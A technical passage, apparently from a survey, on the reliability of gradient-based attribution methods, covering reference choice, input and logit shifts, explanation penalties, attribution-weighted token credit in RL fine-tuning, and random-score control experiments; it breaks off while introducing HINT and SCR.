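A feature that equals its reference value always scores zero. Erion and colleagues note that with a black reference image, black pixels can never appear important, even if a model recognises a magpie by its black feathers. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that gives an output near zero and contains no signal. An output near zero is not enough by itself, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the model's output for "elephant" is zero. Attribution scores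 measured from that reference could then include artifacts of the altered photograph.

For text, the usual reference is a zero embedding, which no real token has, so the model never receives it as input in use. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding naturally represents a word with no importance.

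Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA, they either set every position in the reference to the background frequencies of the four letters or averaged the scores over references made by shuffling each sequence. Expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues, also averages over references, which it takes from the training examples. On synthetic data, it beat integrated gradients with a single reference on 17 of 18 measures, mostly by a few per cent.

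Computing time also limits the choice of attribution method. Erion and colleagues cite an earlier training method that penalised integrated gradients and took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Expected gradients needs as little as one extra gradient computation per step.

### Shifting the inputs

A reference of zero causes a further problem, because the meaning of zero depends on how someone encoded the data. Consider the linear model $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ and the input $(1,3)$. Gradient times input gives 2 and 3, so the second feature ranks higher. Now add 2 to the first feature throughout the data and subtract 4 from the model's bias:

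$$f'(x')=2x_1'+x_2'-4,\qquad x'=(x_1+2,\;x_2).$$

The shifted input is $(3,3)$, and the output is still 5. Every other prediction is unchanged too, but gradient times input now gives scores of 6 and 3, which reverses the ranking. Occlusion with zeros and integrated gradients with a zero reference also give 6 and 3.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, applied the same construction to neural networks. A unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x+b$. If someone adds a fixed vector $m$ to every input and changes the bias to $b-w^\top m$, the unit computes

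$$w^\top(x+m)+b-w^\top m=w^\top x+b .$$

All later layers receive the same values as before, so the two networks give the same output for every pair of corresponding inputs and have the same gradients. Kindermans and colleagues require the scores to be the same too, a property they call input invariance.

The first network had three fully connected layers of 1,024 units and was trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second network received the same pictures with values from −1 to 0. Both had an accuracy of 98.3%. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input gave different maps, as did layer-wise relevance propagation, which amounts to using a zero reference.

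Integrated gradients failed the input-shift test with a reference of zero but passed with a black image, which Kindermans and colleagues defined by the lowest pixel value in the data. When they shifted the pictures by a constant, this reference moved with them, from 0 to −1. When they added a checkered pattern instead, the method failed with the black image too, and the pattern appeared in the map. The lowest pixel value still gave a uniform image, which could not match a shift that varied from pixel to pixel.

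Kindermans and colleagues could even choose what the map would show. To make gradient times input produce a picture $\hat s$ for a given input $x$, they shifted the data by

$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\partial f/\partial x}-x,$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. Multiplying $x+m$ by the gradient gives exactly $\hat s$. They took a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. A cat then appeared in the explanation of a digit, both for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with either reference. PatternAttribution, a method that derives its reference from how the data vary, was not affected.

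Passing the input-shift test is weak evidence that a method is reliable. Guided backpropagation passes because its maps depend on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither, but it fails the randomization tests.

The main reply is that Kindermans and colleagues shifted the data but not the reference. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, calls this unfair and shows that shifting the zero reference by the same constant restores the original map. In the linear example, the reference for the second model becomes $(2,0)$, so the scores are again $2(3-2)=2$ and $3$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states as a general axiom that shifting or stretching the input and the reference together, and adjusting the model to match, must not change the scores. Its example is a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

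Suppose a model's output rises by 1 per degree Celsius. At 10 °C, gradient times input is 10. An equivalent model that takes Fahrenheit has a slope of 5/9 and an input of 50, so its score is 27.8. Measuring both inputs from the freezing point of water makes both scores 10.

Tan also reports that a cross-shaped shift changes the map even when the reference shifts by the same amount, which conflicts with the algebra. For any fixed $m$, the difference $(x+m)-(x'+m)$ equals $x-x'$, and the gradients at corresponding points on the two paths are the same, so integrated gradients must give the same scores. Tan's explanation relies on how the model responds to uniform images, but adding a cross to the reference makes it non-uniform.

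The reply therefore works, but it requires the engineer to know which input represents "nothing here" and to keep track of it through every step of data preparation. Tan instead proposes using as the reference the input for which the model's class probabilities are most nearly equal. This reference moves automatically when the inputs shift, but finding it requires optimising over inputs, which could produce an image with hidden structure of the kind Sundararajan and colleagues warn about.

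### The same shift in a language model

Kindermans and colleagues tested only images. The extension to language models that follows is a derivation made here, not a published experimental result.

Some language models, such as GPT-2 and BERT, learn one vector for each token and another for each position, and add the two. If $E[y_t]$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$ and $P[t]$ is the position's vector, the first layer receives

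$$h_t=E[y_t]+P[t]=\big(E[y_t]+c\big)+\big(P[t]-c\big)$$

for any fixed vector $c$. Adding $c$ to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding therefore leaves $h_t$, and everything that the later layers compute from it, unchanged. GPT-2 also uses the table $E$ to compute its output logits. There the shift adds the same amount to the logit of every possible next token, which does not alter their probabilities.

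Let $u_t$ be the gradient of the log probability of an answer with respect to $h_t$. It is the same before and after the shift. Gradient times token embedding, however, becomes

$$u_t^\top\big(E[y_t]+c\big)=u_t^\top E[y_t]+u_t^\top c .$$

The extra term differs from token to token. Suppose two tokens have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and embeddings $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so their scores are 2 and 1. With $c=(0,3)$, the scores become 2 and 4, and the second token ranks first although the model would write the same text.

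The training loss does not depend on $c$, so the data cannot determine it. Its value comes from the random starting weights, the optimiser and any penalty on large parameters. Such a penalty may keep $c$ small in practice, but the zero embedding has no guaranteed meaning. After the shift, an unimportant word whose embedding had been near zero would lie near $c$.

Integrated gradients with a zero reference and occlusion that replaces a token's embedding with zeros have the same fault. Using a real token's embedding as the reference avoids the fault, because $c$ cancels in the difference between two embeddings. The length of $u_t$, another common score, does not change either.

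Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary position embeddings. These rotate vectors inside the attention layers instead of adding a learned vector to each token, so nothing at the input can absorb $c$. Proving that these models' scores are equally arbitrary would need a different construction.

### Shifting the logits

The output side of a classifier has a similar freedom. A softmax turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities by

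$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Adding the same quantity to all the logits multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that this quantity can be any function $g(x)$ of the input. The gradient of each logit then changes from $\nabla z_i$ to $\nabla z_i+\nabla g$, but the predictions do not change.

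For example, let the logit for "dog" be $3x_1$ and the logit for "cat" be $x_2$. Adding $10x_3$ to both gives the "dog" logit a gradient of $(3,0,10)$. $x_3$ now ranks highest, although it has no effect on any probability.

Gradients of the log probability escape this fault:

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla z_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j .$$

Because the probabilities add up to 1, $\nabla g$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. It cancels for the same reason in the penalty of Ross and colleagues, which uses log probabilities.

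The drawback of log-probability gradients is that they saturate. With two classes, the gradient is $(1-p_1)(\nabla z_1-\nabla z_2)$, and the first factor falls to 0.001 when the model gives its answer a probability of 0.999. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can easily dominate such small gradients, and rescaling the scores to a standard size would enlarge the noise as well. They also show that log-probability gradients can differ greatly between models with nearly equal losses. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its gradient by up to 10.

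The difference between two logits avoids both problems, because its gradient, $\nabla z_1-\nabla z_2$, contains neither $\nabla g$ nor the factor $1-p_1$. For many classes, Shrikumar and colleagues propose subtracting the average contribution over all classes from the contribution to the class of interest.

Logit gradients usually highlight recognisable objects, although the classification loss allows an arbitrary $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the logits also form a rough model of what the images in each class look like. They trained versions of an image classifier with extra loss terms that improved or worsened this implicit model. Accuracy fell from 78% to 72% in the improved version and to 75% in the worsened one. The improved version's gradients identified which pixels could be removed without harming accuracy better than the worsened version's did, even when the test used the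 original classifier. However, a version trained to keep its gradients small also did well, so smoother gradients may explain the result.

Researchers disagree about whether to explain a model's probabilities or its logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, because two equally good models can have the same probabilities and very different logit gradients. They make an exception for Grad-CAM, because its probability gradients tend to vanish when the model is confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite pattern, with the Grad-CAM family doing better on probabilities and methods like integrated gradients doing better on logits. The algebra shows which faults are possible, but we evidently can't tell from it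 which fault does the most harm in a given network.

### Evidence from current language models

If saturation were the main weakness of gradient scores in language models, integrated gradients should clearly beat gradient times input. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Jacobian Scopes*, using six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models had two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and translating from German to English. For each of 1,000 passages per task, the researchers zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20% of tokens and measured the fall in the log probability of the correct next token.

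Integrated gradients did clearly better than gradient times input in only one of the twelve combinations of model and task. It did clearly worse in six, and the two methods were within 0.01 of each other in the other five. In the story task on the smaller Gemma model, removing the tokens selected with integrated gradients lowered the log probability by 0.69, compared with 1.56 for gradient times input.

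The comparison shows that integrated gradients, as people commonly run it, can correct poorly for saturation, but not that gradients rarely saturate in language models. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps along each path, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. The path also starts from the zero embedding and passes through inputs that correspond to no text.

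Liu and colleagues also tested two scores relevant to the logit shift. Semantic Scope measures the sensitivity of one token's logit, so adding the same function to every logit can change the score. Fisher Scope finds the direction in the model's final hidden state that most affects the whole probability distribution. It then measures each input token's influence along that direction, which stays the same when the same linear function of the hidden state is added to every logit. Fisher Scope did better than Semantic Scope in all twelve combinations, though often by only a few hundredths. This fits the theory, but the two scores differ in other ways, and Liu and colleagues did not test the explanation by shifting the logits.

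In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) add second derivatives and a masking term to token scores, because they consider linear approximations inadequate for language models that generate text. They report more faithful scores than existing methods across several models. Second derivatives would not help in the disease example, though, because the function is flat around $(1,1)$ and its second derivatives are zero there too. Masking one sign at a time would not change the output either.

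## How an error in a score changes the training update

An error in a score affects training differently depending on whether the score is used as a penalty or as a weight. If the score is a penalty, the optimiser reduces it directly and stops once it is small, even if the model still uses the feature. A score used as a weight determines how far each token's probability moves, but the optimiser cannot act on it directly.

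### A zero gradient at every training point

For a feature marked as irrelevant whose gradient is $g$, the penalty of Ross and colleagues pushes the parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\nabla_\theta\, g^2 = 2g\,\nabla_\theta\, g .$$

If $g$ is zero, the penalty adds nothing to the update, however much the model depends on the feature, so it has no effect on a saturated feature. If the penalty is on gradient times input, its contribution to the update also contains the factor $x^2$, so it also has no effect on a feature whose value is zero.

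Ross and colleagues knew that gradients can be small where a model is confident, but they still considered gradients the right tool for shaping the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another.

Suppose the grey square in the corner of a digit image has shade $u=0$ for every training image of a 3 and $u=1$ for every training image of a 7. Let the model's output contain the term

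$$h(u)=3u^2-2u^3 .$$

This term is 0 for the 3s and 1 for the 7s, so the model can classify every training image by the square alone. Its slope is $6u(1-u)$, which is zero at both shades. The penalty is therefore zero on the whole training set, and the model still classifies a 3 with a light square as a 7.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use a second-order expansion to show what the penalty leaves out. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, and let $\xi$ be a change in the input. Then

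$$f(x+m\odot\xi)\;\approx\; f(x)+\nabla f(x)^{\top}(m\odot\xi)+\tfrac12\,(m\odot\xi)^{\top}H(x)\,(m\odot\xi),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The penalty shrinks only the middle term. For the grey square at $u=0$ the middle term is zero and the last term is $3\xi^2$, which grows as the shade moves away from its training value.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports the same failure in a trained network. The data had two features, and training penalised the gradient with respect to the second. The resulting decision boundary was nearly vertical at all the training points, as it should be for a model that ignores the second feature. Between and beyond those points it curved, so the prediction still depended on that feature. A strong penalty on the size of the parameters straightened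 the boundary.

They also analysed Gaussian processes, a regression method that lets the user set how smooth the fitted functions are. Even when the derivative with respect to the irrelevant feature was fixed at zero at every training point, changing that feature still changed the predictions. Keeping this change small required very smooth functions, which may fit the relevant features badly.

### Perturbing the features instead

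Heo and colleagues therefore replaced the gradient with actual changes to the input:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

For each example, the method searches for the change to the irrelevant features that most worsens the model's prediction, within a limit of $\kappa$ per feature, and trains the model to answer correctly despite that change. No attribution score appears in this loss, so a faulty score cannot distort it. Ross and colleagues had avoided perturbations because someone has to decide which changes make sense in each domain.

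The inner maximum is hard to compute. One version, PGD-Ex, searches for it by taking gradient steps on the input. Another, IBP-Ex, calculates an interval guaranteed to contain every output the changes could produce.

PGD-Ex reached 78.5% accuracy on its worst class in photographs of plant leaves, where ordinary models rely on the background, compared with 68.2% for the gradient penalty. On skin lesions, where many harmless cases carry a coloured patch, the figures were 64.4% and 60.2%. Adding random noise to the irrelevant features worked much less well than searching for the worst change to them, and on the skin lesions it did no better than ordinary training.

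Training with perturbations works less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has $D$ irrelevant features, each an exact copy of the label, and one relevant feature with noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random perturbations gives the relevant feature a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$ and $D=90$, this weight is 0.1, and the irrelevant features share the remaining 0.9.

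A harder version of Decoy MNIST showed the same weakness. Half of each image was a coloured block that revealed the label, placed at random on either side of the digit. The gradient penalty reached 72.5% accuracy and PGD-Ex 67.6%, but the two together reached 96.9%.

Heo and colleagues compared gradients in the two halves of these images to find out why the combination helped. The typical gradient on the coloured block was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex. By the raw score, the penalised model relied on the block almost 3,000 times less. But the ratio of the block's gradient to the digit's was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with IBP-Ex, so relative to the digit, the block mattered about five times more in the penalised model. The penalty had lowered the scores largely by making the model less sensitive to the whole image.

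### Penalising the gradient in a neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues kept the gradient but stopped relying on its value at a single point. Their method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient that occurs anywhere nearby:

$$\mathcal L_{R4}=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\| .$$

In the grey-square example, a search within 0.1 of the training shade finds a slope of at least 0.54, so the penalty is no longer zero and training can act on it.

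If $\delta$ is the largest masked gradient within the radius $\epsilon$, the output can change by at most $\delta\epsilon$ when the irrelevant features move within that radius. This follows from the mean-value theorem, which limits a function's total change by its steepest slope, and it guarantees nothing beyond the radius. Ghitu and colleagues give a slightly looser bound, which they derive by assuming that a small gradient implies small second derivatives. That assumption is false in general, since $\frac{\delta}{k}\sin(kx)$ never has a slope above $\delta$ but can have a second derivative of $\delta k$. Their bound still holds, because the mean-value theorem gives a tighter one without the assumption.

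Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes to the masked features and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for the worst change with gradient steps. Both can underestimate the true maximum. Cert-R4 passes intervals forward and backward through the network to get an upper limit. This takes up to four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass, and the limit becomes very loose in large networks.

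The formulas for all three measure the gradient's change from its value at the training point, not its size. As written, they would let a model depend linearly on a masked feature without penalty, which the stated objective would not allow.

The table gives each method's percentage accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst. Decoy DERM adds coloured patches to skin images. Decoy IMDB adds "spielberg" to positive film reviews and "jonah" to negative ones. ISIC and Plant contain real photographs of skin and leaves, respectively.

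| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22 | 48 | 0.1 | 52 | 53 |
| Gradient penalty | 85 | 68 | 65 | 63 | 65 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 88 | 70 | – | 71 | 76 |
| Rand-R4 | 89 | 69 | 74 | 78 | 66 |
| Adv-R4 | 90 | 70 | 83 | 67 | 79 |
| Cert-R4 | 95 | 78 | – | 72 | 82 |

Cert-R4 clearly leads on the two synthetic image sets. Elsewhere the results vary a lot between runs. For example, the standard deviation is 29 points for Rand-R4 on the leaf photographs and 9 for Cert-R4 on ISIC. Cert-R4 also lost accuracy quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the size of the network.

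Their other experiments cast doubt on how much the older penalties contributed by themselves. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the gradient penalty and of IBP-Ex depended heavily on weight decay, the term that keeps parameters small, and hardly at all on how many training images had masks. Cert-R4, by contrast, worked without weight decay and collapsed only when there were no masks.

On ISIC, the gradient penalty cut the possible variation of the gradient from 0.42 to 0.0017 on the coloured patches and from 0.45 to 0.002 on the rest of the image. Average accuracy fell from 82% to 73%. As in the experiment with coloured blocks, the scores on the irrelevant region became tiny because the model had become less sensitive to the whole image.

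Errors in the mask also affect training. When Ghitu and colleagues moved, shrank and enlarged the masks, enlarging them did the most harm, because an enlarged mask also penalises features that the task needs.

### Training that changes the maps indirectly

Training can change a model's saliency maps without changing its predictions. Even a loss that contains no attribution scores can change the maps, which may then score better on one measure and worse on another.

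Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered slightly to raise its loss as much as possible. The resulting saliency maps concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. However, relative output stability, a measure for which lower values are better, worsened from 2.33 to 2.55 for plain gradients on CIFAR-10 and from 11.0 to 13.1 on pictures of clothing.

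That measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits. If the map changes by 0.1 and the logits by 0.2, the ratio is 0.5. If adversarial training then halves the change in the logits but not the change in the map, the ratio doubles to 1. Sparser maps can also raise the ratio, because the measure divides by each score and more of their scores are near zero. Bhusal and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't establish that the maps themselves change more. For a training pipeline, the map's stability under noise is easier to interpret, although a stable map can still be wrong.

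### What a stop-gradient prevents

With training weights, the loss on a token is $w_t\ell_t$, and without a stop-gradient its derivative has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta(w_t\ell_t)=w_t\nabla_\theta\ell_t+\ell_t\nabla_\theta w_t .$$

The term $w_t\nabla_\theta\ell_t$ trains the model to write the token more or less often. The term $\ell_t\nabla_\theta w_t$ trains it to change the attribution score, which can lower the loss without improving any answer.

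This second effect pushes the scores in an arbitrary direction, which depends on which form of the loss is used. Reinforcement learning code may write the token loss as $-\hat A\log\pi$ or as $-\hat A\rho$, where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Just after sampling, $\rho$ is 1 and both forms give the same update to the policy. But for a correct rollout, the optimiser could lower the first loss, which is positive, by shrinking the weight, and the second, which is negative, by enlarging it.

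Pala and colleagues add a stop-gradient in GRAIL to prevent the optimiser from lowering the loss by changing the scores within an update. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes a method that also prevents this, by computing its weights once and storing them as fixed coefficients.

Neither makes the scores correct. If an artifact gives a token twice the weight it deserves, the token gets twice the update it deserves. Nor do the scores stay independent of training, because the pipeline recomputes them from the changed model:

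$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\sum_t w_t(\theta_k)\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_k}(y_t),\qquad w_t(\theta_k)\;\to\;w_t(\theta_{k+1}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. A stop-gradient acts within each step of this sequence and does not affect the link between steps, where a feedback loop would form.

### How a filler word becomes a habit

Suppose a language model starts a sentence with "So" half the time and "Thus" the other half, and the choice has no effect on whether the final answer is right. The model answers half of the questions correctly. A correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, as in variants of GRPO that do not divide by the standard deviation.

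An artifact gives "So" a weight of 2.0 and "Thus" a weight of 0.5. The pipeline applies these weights only to wrong rollouts and gives every token in a correct rollout a weight of 1. Pala and colleagues tried this setting with GRAIL. The update to the logit of "So" is the advantage times the weight of the written word times the derivative of that word's log probability with respect to the logit. When "So" has a probability of 0.5, the derivative is $1-0.5=0.5$ if the model wrote "So" and $-0.5$ if it wrote "Thus".

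| Rollout | Word | Advantage × weight | Derivative | Update to "So" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | So | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Correct | Thus | 0.5 × 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | So | −0.5 × 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| Wrong | Thus | −0.5 × 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.125 |

The four cases are equally common, so the average update is $-0.375/4\approx-0.094$. This artifact in the scores makes "So" rarer during training, although the reward does not penalize the word. If the logits of the two words moved by the average amount at each step, the share of "So" would fall from 50% to 45% after one step and to about 17% after ten. The drift slows as the word becomes rare, but nothing in the reward reverses it.

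When all rollouts get the same weights, the correct ones contribute +0.50 and −0.125, the wrong ones contribute −0.50 and +0.125, and the average is zero. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* proves the symmetry behind this cancellation for plain GRPO, where reversing the sign of the advantage exactly reverses the update at every token. Weights that don't depend on whether the answer was right preserve this symmetry, but weighting only the wrong rollouts breaks it.

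The general reason comes from an old result about policy gradients. Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, compare two kinds of term that one might add to the advantage. A term $b(s)$ that depends only on the text so far has no effect on average, because

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0 .$$

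If the term also depends on the chosen word $a$, it cannot be factored out of the sum, and the result need not be zero. A weight adds such a term, since $w_a\hat A=\hat A+(w_a-1)\hat A$. Thomas and Brunskill also derive a correction that removes the bias for one family of methods, but simply multiplying by a weight includes no such correction.

The cancellation for all rollouts is also less general than it looks. It needs an average advantage of zero at the point where the model chooses the word. Suppose the model has just found the right substitution and now succeeds 90% of the time. The average advantage there is $0.9\times0.5-0.1\times0.5=0.4$, and the expected update to "So" is

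$$0.4\times 0.5\times 0.5\times(2.0-0.5)=+0.15 .$$

After a bad step that leaves a 10% chance of success, the drift is −0.15. The drift may average to zero over good and bad beginnings, but the model can still learn to write "So" after promising steps and "Thus" after poor ones. These figures are calculated from the update rule, not measured in experiments, and they assume that the weights stay fixed.

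Plain GRPO also makes errors on filler tokens, because the update to each token carries the credit of all the others, as *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* points out. In the example, an unweighted rollout moves "So" up or down by 0.25, with an average of zero. With the artifact weights on wrong rollouts, the average becomes −0.094, with a spread of about 0.30. Over 100 independent rollouts, the noise in the average shrinks to about 0.03, a third of that drift, so larger batches would make the habit form more reliably.

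A biased update can still raise performance. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined methods that subtract a term that depends on the chosen action. Their inventors had reported large gains and attributed them to reduced noise, but the gains came instead from bias introduced by implementation details. Better benchmark results from a weighting method are therefore weak evidence that its weights assign credit correctly.

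### Where an error has the most effect

The damage from a wrong weight also depends on the probability the model gave the token. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the size of a token's gradient lies between two values proportional to $|w|(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is that probability and $w$ is approximately the token's advantage. The proof assumes a limit on how much each layer of the network can shrink or stretch signals.

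A weight of 5 on a token with probability 0.99 gives a factor of $5\times(1-0.99)=0.05$. A weight of 0.5 on a token with probability 0.5 gives 0.25, five times as much. Score errors therefore do little harm on nearly certain tokens, such as the second half of a long word, but have a large effect where several words are plausible. Filler at the start of a sentence often falls at such a point.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measured this imbalance. Tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times as large as the gradient from all tokens together, which is possible because the gradients of other tokens partly cancel it. Tokens with a probability above 0.8 produced a gradient half as large as the gradient from all tokens.

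Because of the same fact, an artifact could feed back into the scores. In the film recommendation study by Mamie and van den Bergh, rarer words tended to receive higher attribution scores. If a filler word's score also rose as the model used it less, each update against "So" would raise the word's weight and strengthen the next update, amplifying the drift. If the score depended only on the word's embedding and the embedding hardly changed, the weight would stay constant and the drift would continue without speeding up.

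### Normalising a saturated score

GRAIL scores a token by the effect of its embedding on the loss of the final answer, $L_{ans}=-\sum_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of the answer's $k$-th token. Like other log-probability gradients, each term's gradient contains the factor $1-p_k$, so it saturates, approaching zero, when the model is confident. High confidence is probably common here because a model has often stated its result before it writes the final answer.

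Raw scores would therefore be tiny for a confident rollout and have almost no effect as weights. Pala and colleagues rescale them. They take logarithms, because a few tokens score thousands of times higher than the rest, and then standardise within the rollout:

$$z_t=\frac{\log(s_t+\varepsilon)-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad w_t=1+0.5\,z_t ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log scores and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant.

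If the answer is a single token, taking the logarithm of the scores and subtracting the mean corrects almost all of the saturation, because the factor $1-p$ multiplies every score equally and becomes a constant that the subtraction removes. A rollout with scores from 0.001 to 0.01 gets the same weights as one with scores from 1 to 10, provided that all the scores are much larger than $\varepsilon$. This corrects only the shared factor, so a token whose own gradient vanished, for instance because the solution states the same result twice, still ranks low.

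When an answer has several tokens, the least certain one tends to determine how the words in the reasoning are ranked. Suppose the answer is "12.50" and the model assigns 99.9% probability to every part except the last zero, which gets 90%. The factors are 0.001 for the other parts and 0.1 for the zero. Unless the other parts are far more sensitive to the reasoning, the scores mostly reflect which words made the model write ".50" rather than ".5". After standardisation, those words receive the largest weights in the solution. This error is systematic wherever the format of answers is less certain than their content, so it would not average out.

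Standardising also hides cases where no token mattered, because the values $z_t$ always have a standard deviation of 1, however small the original differences were. If the scores were normally distributed noise, about 16% of the tokens would still get a weight of 0.5 or less, and about 2% would get 2 or more.

Rounding is one source of such noise. GRAIL's training runs used bfloat16, a number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. A probability of 0.999 is therefore rounded to 1, and $1-p$ becomes 0. Software often computes these last steps at higher precision, which avoids this error, but the gradient still accumulates rounding errors as it passes back through the network. Noise that changes from rollout to rollout should largely average out, but it slows learning.

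The constant $\varepsilon$ causes a different problem when the scores are much smaller than it is. Then $\log(s_t+\varepsilon)\approx\log\varepsilon+s_t/\varepsilon$, and standardising this gives the same result as standardising the raw scores. The logarithm therefore no longer reduces the influence of the few extreme tokens, and this happens in the rollouts where the model was most confident.

### What clipping limits

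GRAIL restricts its weights to the range from 0.5 to 5.0. Because $w_t=1+0.5z_t$, a token reaches the lower limit when its log score is one standard deviation below the mean, but reaches the upper limit only at eight standard deviations above. In practice, the limits prevent very small weights but almost never reduce large ones. If the scores are bell-shaped, the lower limit also raises the average weight by about 4%, so a pipeline that weights only wrong rollouts penalises them slightly more than it rewards correct ones.

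*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* keeps weights between $1/\lambda$ and $\lambda$, with an average of 1 in each response. Setting $\lambda=2$ allows the weights of 2.0 and 0.5 in the filler example. With $\lambda=1.2$, the most extreme weights are 1.2 and 0.83, and the drift for wrong rollouts shrinks from −0.094 to −0.023. Tighter limits slow the drift without changing its direction, and they reduce the effect of correct scores by the same proportion.

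GRPO also clips the probability ratio $\rho$. Yang and colleagues explain that a token's update stops when its advantage is negative and $\rho$ is below a lower limit, or when its advantage is positive and $\rho$ is above an upper limit. A positive weight doesn't change these limits. Just after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

GRAIL uses a lower limit of 0.8 on the ratio, so one batch of rollouts can penalise "So" only until its probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40. The next batch starts again from a ratio of 1 and can reduce the probability to 0.32. After seven batches it could be about 0.10. Ratio clipping therefore prevents sudden changes, but a systematic error in the scores can still change the probability gradually over many batches.

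A penalty for moving away from the original model would resist the drift more directly, because it grows as the word frequencies move further from their starting values. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* keeps such a penalty, while Pala and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments.

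## Experiments that replace the scores with random or inverted ones

Adding attribution scores to training can have side effects besides changing which features a model relies on. A penalty can make the model less sensitive to the whole image, as it did on the skin photographs, and token weights can make every update larger. Such side effects may raise accuracy even if the scores are meaningless.

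A substitution control separates such side effects from the information in the scores. The experimenter trains another model with the same loss, data and settings but replaces the scores with random, shuffled or inverted ones. If $A$ is test accuracy, the gain over ordinary training splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{none}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{substitute}})}_{\text{information in the scores}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{substitute}}-A_{\text{none}})}_{\text{side effects}} .$$

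Suppose a method raises accuracy from 40% to 48%, and the same method with random scores reaches 47%. The information in the scores then accounts for one of the eight points. But random scores can lower accuracy by pushing the model away from features it needs, and the gap between 48% and 47% would then overstate what the real scores contributed.

Inversion gives the highest scores to the features that the method ranked lowest. If the ranking matters, inverted scores should do worse than random ones.

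### Human cues, inverted cues and random cues

A visual question answering model receives a picture and a written question. Many such models guess from the question alone, for instance by answering "no" to most yes-or-no questions because "no" was the more common answer in training. The VQA-CPv2 benchmark exposes this because the common answers in its test set differ from those in its training set.

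Two methods from 2019 tried to make models use the picture. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, introduced one called HINT, and Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, introduced the other, SCR. Both score a region of the image with the plain gradient. If $v_i$ is the list of numbers that describes region $i$, and $P(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$, the score is

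$$S(a,v_i)=\sum_d\frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{i,d}} .$$

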